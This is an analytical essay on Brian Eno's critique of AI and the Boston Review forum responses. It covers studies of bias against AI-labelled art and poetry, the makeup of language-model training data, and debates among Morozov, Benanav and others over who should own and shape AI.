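He gives the example of an orchestra playing a piece of music in a concert hall and "a kid in a bedroom" recreating it with a good sample bank. He says we feel differently about the two, even if the music is exactly the same. Psychologists have tested this idea by changing only what people believe about a work's origin. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, ran six experiments with 2,965 people. Participants valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even when they said they couldn't tell it from human work, and even when they believed a person had worked with the AI.

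Porter and Machery (2024) found the same bias in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, but their other results fit poorly with Eno's argument. They showed 1,634 people poems by famous poets mixed with ChatGPT's imitations. Participants correctly guessed whether a poem was by a human or AI only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities. They gave poems lower ratings when told that AI had written them, whether or not it had. But overall they rated the AI poems more highly than the human ones.

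Eno is therefore right that the backstory matters, but people in these experiments responded to the backstory they believed, and a false label worked as well as a true one. This strengthens his complaint that AI hides where its output came from, since readers who care about origins can't learn them from the text, but it weakens his suggestion that we soon notice how bad the output is. However, the participants were not poetry experts, and each read only a few poems, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have been bored after fifty.

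James Boswell records that Johnson made the remark about the dog in 1763, when he was talking about a woman preaching. Eno told Klein he couldn't remember what it had been about. Johnson misjudged what women could do, and a judgement of AI songwriting made in 2024 could turn out to be just as wrong.

Eno's point about intention doesn't depend on how well the machine performs, but it seems inconsistent with his own work. Wind chimes and tape loops have no intentions either, though a person chose the materials with something in mind. The intentions he finds missing in AI must then be those of the people involved, and a song made from a one-line prompt may involve very little intention. This makes intention part of a work's provenance, and Eno doesn't have to argue about whether machines have minds.

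### What the models learned from

Eno extends the point about provenance to the text used to train AI. He says it comes from printed books by a sliver of the English-speaking world, and compares the result to Weisswurst made from scraps on the butcher's floor. He is mostly wrong about the books. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the training mix for GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. About 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. Later mixes moved further from books. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a mix with 17% computer code and 25% mathematics and reasoning.

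A model trained on forums, manuals and fan fiction has learned from a much wider range of writing than Eno describes. Books still matter to AI companies, though. According to a US court ruling of June 2025, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

Eno is closer to the truth about language. English made up 93% of GPT-3's training text by word count, though only about one person in five speaks it. The category for other languages made up 8% of the tokens in Llama 3's training mix. The web also leaves out much that people know but never write down, including a good deal of what musicians teach each other by playing together, and adding more web pages won't correct that.

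Outsiders now find it harder to check what data models are trained on. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't publish a breakdown of the training data, as it had for GPT-3. Without such details, it is harder to explain the munge as well as to trace provenance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different companies' models may give such similar answers because they share sources of data or were trained on text written by other models. They couldn't settle the question because the companies keep the details of their training private.

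## Where Eno agrees and disagrees with Morozov and the other respondents

Morozov and Eno agree that AI could do much more for the public than it does, and that the circumstances of its development explain why it doesn't. Eno blames its development by companies that answer to investors. Morozov goes back to the 1950s and blames the idea of AI's founders that intelligence consists in reaching goals, as well as the military and corporate sponsors who found that idea useful. A change of owners, even to a public body, could leave that idea in place, so it would satisfy Eno more easily than Morozov.

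Eno and Morozov also differ in their politics. Eno objects to companies run "primarily for profit", which leaves room for a market economy with some public or charitable AI. In his reply to the respondents, Morozov writes that technological development today is "fundamentally capitalist" and so opposed to human flourishing and ecological survival. He wants countries, or groups of countries, to find noncapitalist paths for their whole societies. His model is again Latin America in the 1970s, where reformers drew on dependency theory, the view that rich countries keep poor ones poor through the terms of trade and investment. Morozov admits he has no easy answer for the United States.

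### The app, the songs and the stone

Morozov enjoyed making his language app, while Eno found the songwriting programs tedious, largely because they asked the machine to do different things. Morozov wanted to learn languages but not programming, so he had ChatGPT write the code for an app to practise with. Eno asked for songs, which he likes making himself. A keen programmer might feel about Morozov's app as Eno feels about the songs. Whether AI takes away something valuable therefore depends on which part of the work a person cares about, and Eno says he is speaking "as an artist".

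Eno and Morozov are closer on play. Eno writes that its magic is "seeing the commonplace transforming into the meaningful", which is what happens when Storm's wanderer sees a spearhead in a stone. But Eno adds that we need to sense a thing's "humble beginnings" before what it turns into can awe us. The wanderer's stone meets this condition because anyone can see that it is a stone, while a paragraph from a language model doesn't because the reader can't see what went into it.

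Morozov says in his lead essay that whether something counts as a tool or a plaything often depends on who is looking at it. His examples are Marcel Duchamp, who declared a urinal a work of art titled *Fountain*, and Eno, who peed into it to make it subversive again after it had become a gallery exhibit. But someone who didn't know where the object came from wouldn't understand either gesture, so the example supports Eno's point about provenance at least as well as it supports Morozov's.

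Morozov mentions Eno only once in his reply. He says that play "can certainly help" and approvingly quotes Eno's sentence about its magic. He adds that he doesn't mean following the rules of a game, as in soccer or chess. He wants people to stop doubting that another world is possible, since the same ingredients can produce very different results. He does not answer Eno's points about who owns AI or how dull the tools are.

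### The other seven responses

Most of the other respondents also think that a few companies have too much control over AI. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Trust Issues*, use Eno's word "provenance", but they mean the origins of the model rather than of the text it produces. They say that a handful of companies decide in secret what data to use, whose biases to allow and which questions a model may answer. The respondents disagree about what should replace this arrangement.

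| | Who should shape AI? | For what ends? | By what means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eno | Owners who don't put profit first | The public good; helping artists see patterns in their work | Doesn't say |
| Morozov | Societies that leave capitalist development behind | Ecological reason | A radical political project |
| Schneier and Sanders | Democratic governments and civil society | Solving problems with AI that people can trust | Public investment in open models |
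| Ongweso | Public investors | Research outside the market | Taxes, limits on venture capital, public ownership |
| Merchant | Workers whose jobs AI threatens | Work on the workers' own terms | Refusal, then a wider movement |
| Liu | The public, through politics | Values that people have argued over openly | Taking the idea of AI back from billionaires |
| Tang | Citizens, with governments and engineers | Collaboration and self-government | Public digital infrastructure |
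| Winograd | Trusts neither companies nor today's governments | Human care and concern | Tools that support people; leaves the politics open |
| Myers West and Kak | People the industry has shut out | Their own visions of the future | Political power, not just consultation |

### Problems, play and care

Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders, a data scientist, see nothing wrong with solving problems. They point out that Morozov himself used AI to pursue the explicit goal of learning languages. Winograd also reads the lead essay as praise for a playful life without problems or goals. Morozov replies that they have misunderstood him. He says Storm's wanderer doesn't go out looking for stones but does have long-term projects, which are why a particular stone strikes the wanderer as useful.

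Morozov's revised position is more sensible than the one his critics were criticising, but their reading was fair, because he had written in Boston Review that eolithism has "no predefined problems to solve, no fixed goals to pursue". The revised version also suits his app better, since he had been studying languages for more than twenty years when he noticed the feature that gave him the idea.

Winograd's main objection is that Morozov leaves out care. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who said the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". Winograd sees the same problem in officials who understand your concern but have to follow the rules. He doesn't think playful machines would be better than efficient ones if they cared just as little. Morozov answers that care is central to his idea of intelligence, because people use their intelligence to respond to the things in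 the world that call for their care.

Winograd also describes Musicolour, a machine Gordon Pask and Robin McKinnon-Wood built in 1953 that turned a musician's playing into a visual display and learned from the exchange. Pask said the performer trained the machine "and it played a game with him", so that together they achieved effects the performer couldn't have achieved alone. Eno hopes AI will nudge artists into unfamiliar territory in much the same way.

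Yet neither Winograd nor Morozov wants to follow Pask. Winograd thinks more important things than play are at stake. Morozov wants a project outside AI that would use some of its technologies to develop people's moral reasoning, political imagination and aesthetic appreciation, and he says he is not asking for more playful AI. Eno's wish is more modest, but a few programmers could start on it without waiting for a political movement.

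### Money and workers

Eno leaves open who else might own AI, while Schneier and Sanders want governments and civil society to build models as a public good. They cite BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience research collaboration developed in 2022 with freely licensed data and public computers, and SEA-LION, which Singapore's government built for the languages of Southeast Asia. These examples show that public projects can produce models, but not that they can keep up with the companies. Ongweso, who writes on technology and finance, reports that by the time he wrote, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had spent $106 billion in 2024 on expanding their AI infrastructure and capabilities.

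Ongweso's figures also complicate Eno's warning about venture capital. Ongweso says just three technology companies outspent venture capitalists on AI by two to one in 2023. Eno's argument about profit covers those companies too, but Ongweso's remedies are aimed at venture capital. He would tax the gains investors make as start-ups rise in value and stop pension funds from investing in venture capital. He credits a 1979 rule change, which let pension funds invest more, with helping the industry grow from $100–200 million in the 1970s to $4 billion by the end of the 1980s. The two measures may have little effect on companies that pay for their data centres out of their own profits.

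Ongweso has more drastic ideas. He would like a public investment authority, which the law professor Saule Omarova has designed, to buy stakes in projects that serve the public. He suggests that the public might eventually seize computing infrastructure and either run it or shut it down. He concedes it is unclear how anyone would defeat the companies and investors who would oppose this.

Merchant looks to workers, and he shares Eno's regard for the Luddites, the English clothworkers who attacked machinery in the 1810s. Eno says the Luddites, not the mill owners, understood the machinery's wider effects. Merchant retells an argument between a Luddite leader, George Mellor, and an apprentice saddlemaker, John Booth, though he warns that the historian who first recorded it surely embellished it. Booth said machines could be a blessing "if society were differently constituted". Mellor replied,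 "If, if, if!" and asked what use such sermons were to starving men.

Like Booth, Eno blames the owners more than the machine. Mellor's reply to Booth is therefore a good objection to Eno too. Better owners are hypothetical, but an illustrator who loses commissions to AI needs help now. Merchant notes that Booth eventually joined the Luddites.

His modern example suggests that workers can gain some control over a technology without owning it. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and refused to let studios generate scripts with AI. They won the right to decide how to use it in their own writing for the three years of the contract. This is a more concrete achievement than any other in the forum's discussion of generative AI, but it may be hard to repeat because the writers have an unusually powerful union, as Merchant says, while many illustrators and copywriters work freelance.

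Liu, a former software engineer, is more concerned with whose values AI serves. In her response she imagines a sales bot that talks customers into spending more. She says it does this because the company wants money, not because it is the intelligent thing to do. The example resembles Eno's argument about engagement, and she is as impatient with Andreessen as he is. But her remedy starts with how people think about AI rather than with who owns it. She thinks AI might become "moderately useful" if people stopped expecting it to save them.

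In a joint reply to this group, Morozov calls reforms of funding, work and transparency important, but thinks people should also ask what they hope to achieve by using technology to enhance intelligence. This question is reasonable for a research programme, but it would not have satisfied Mellor.

### Governments and the public

Tang offers a less confrontational route and a history that nearly reverses Morozov's. J. C. R. Licklider, an official at the Pentagon's research agency, saw computers as partners for people. He used defence money to support some of the first computer science departments and to connect them through the network that became the internet. Then opposition to the Vietnam War helped produce the Mansfield Amendments, which stopped the military from funding basic research. According to Tang, this forced the agency to concentrate on weapons and left networking open to corporate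 monopolies, as Licklider had warned. So military money paid for some of the more open and sociable kinds of computing, and its withdrawal did some of the damage. Morozov does not respond to this, although it is one of the most serious objections to his thought experiment.

Tang praises Japanese factories that involved workers in improving production, and India's Agri Stack, which Tang says has brought public services and payments to more than 100 million farmers without bank accounts. Morozov replies that the factories remained hierarchical and pursued higher productivity. He thinks India's public systems mainly help the country's own capitalists avoid paying Silicon Valley. He may be right about who gains most, but farmers who can now receive payments have gained something too. Neither Tang nor Morozov says how much influence the farmers have over the system, which they would need to show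 to support a claim about public participation.

Winograd doubts that government control would be better than corporate control, given today's governments. Morozov agrees with him that it is hard to say what a radical political project would look like today, but does not directly address his doubt about government control.

Myers West and Kak, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, are just as wary of public consultation. Regulators and companies may invite teachers, nurses or tenants to discuss the AI systems that affect them, but the discussions change little when the companies keep the power. The companies can even cite people's participation as evidence of public support. This is also a problem for Eno's later call to involve the public while a technology is still emerging. Unless people have some way to stop or change a product, their involvement may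 only make it look more acceptable.

Eno separates the technology from its owners. Myers West and Kak do not discuss him, but another of their arguments makes that separation harder. They argue that the industry's preference for ever larger models suits the few companies with the most data and computing power. Those companies influence which benchmarks researchers use and what counts as progress, so even public projects may end up copying them. Morozov does not address this argument. He replies only that they have mistaken him for an optimist about technology, and that he used the Latin American projects to show that new ideas about technology achieve little without political change.

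### Would new owners be enough?

Eno's premise is that AI's biggest problem is "not intrinsic" to it, as he said in the interview Simpson reported. Morozov challenged a similar view among socialists in *Socialism After AI*, a December 2025 essay in The Ideas Letter that does not discuss Eno. He accused them of treating technology as neutral equipment that capitalism misuses and a better society could simply put to better use.

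Morozov thinks a society can't settle its values first and then apply them to AI, and he uses language models as his example. Companies trained them on text they had scraped cheaply, and chose a chat interface that encourages people to become attached. New owners would inherit those choices, along with users whom the product had already changed, since people work out what they think about authorship, teaching or intimacy partly by talking to chatbots. Morozov would rather have many experiments, such as a city's own model for its schools and clinics, or models that artists and archivists build for endangered languages. He wants socialists to ask what machines "let people do and become" as well as who owns them.

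His main target was Aaron Benanav of Cornell University, who had published a plan for a post-capitalist economy in *New Left Review* earlier that year. Under his plan, firms would still compete but could not keep their surpluses to invest. Boards of experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society would choose among firms' investment proposals based on their social benefits and costs, not their financial return.

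Benanav replied in early 2026 with *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter. He denies that he treats technology as neutral. Technologies change how people live and what they want, he says, and whoever controls investment decides which ones grow. Morozov's experiments would compete with each other, and with urgent needs such as clean energy, for money, computing power and skilled workers. In Benanav's example, a school may freely try out existing AI tools, but an application designed for its whole district might use 20 to 30 million points, the plan's unit of investment, from an annual education budget of 100 million. Morozov doesn't say who would decide whether the application is worth giving up other projects.

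Morozov's answer, *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, appeared in the same issue of The Ideas Letter. He points out that he had asked for institutions that could support experiments "at scale, with real resources". He objects to the boards because values that come from "distant committees" feel alien to people even when the values are good, and he doubts that anyone would fight for a society of endless meetings. He may be right about the meetings, but he also accepts that Benanav wanted blueprints and that he himself had supplied "a mood board", so he still has no answer to the question about the district's budget.

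Leif Weatherby of New York University disagrees with both men. *Automate the C-Suite*, his contribution to the Ideas Letter issue, argues that AI embodies capitalism's way of making decisions. AI descends from the mathematics of optimisation, which developed alongside free-market economics after the Second World War. One early result was George Dantzig's simplex algorithm, which finds the highest or lowest value of a chosen quantity within a set of limits. If Weatherby is right, AI's basic logic would remain capitalist under new owners. But the algorithm doesn't determine which quantity to choose, and Weatherby himself notes that Dantzig's work also suggested the possibility of a planned economy. The same mathematics could therefore serve very different economic systems.

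Most of the faults Morozov lists, such as the cheap scraping and the chat interface, come from companies' commercial decisions. This supports Eno's view that the owners are to blame, but it also suggests that replacing them later may not undo what they have built. Eno's own experience raises a harder problem for his premise. The songwriting programs bored him and taught him almost nothing, and he might have felt the same if a public laboratory had made them. The laboratory would have to build a different kind of tool, and public ownership alone would not determine which kind.
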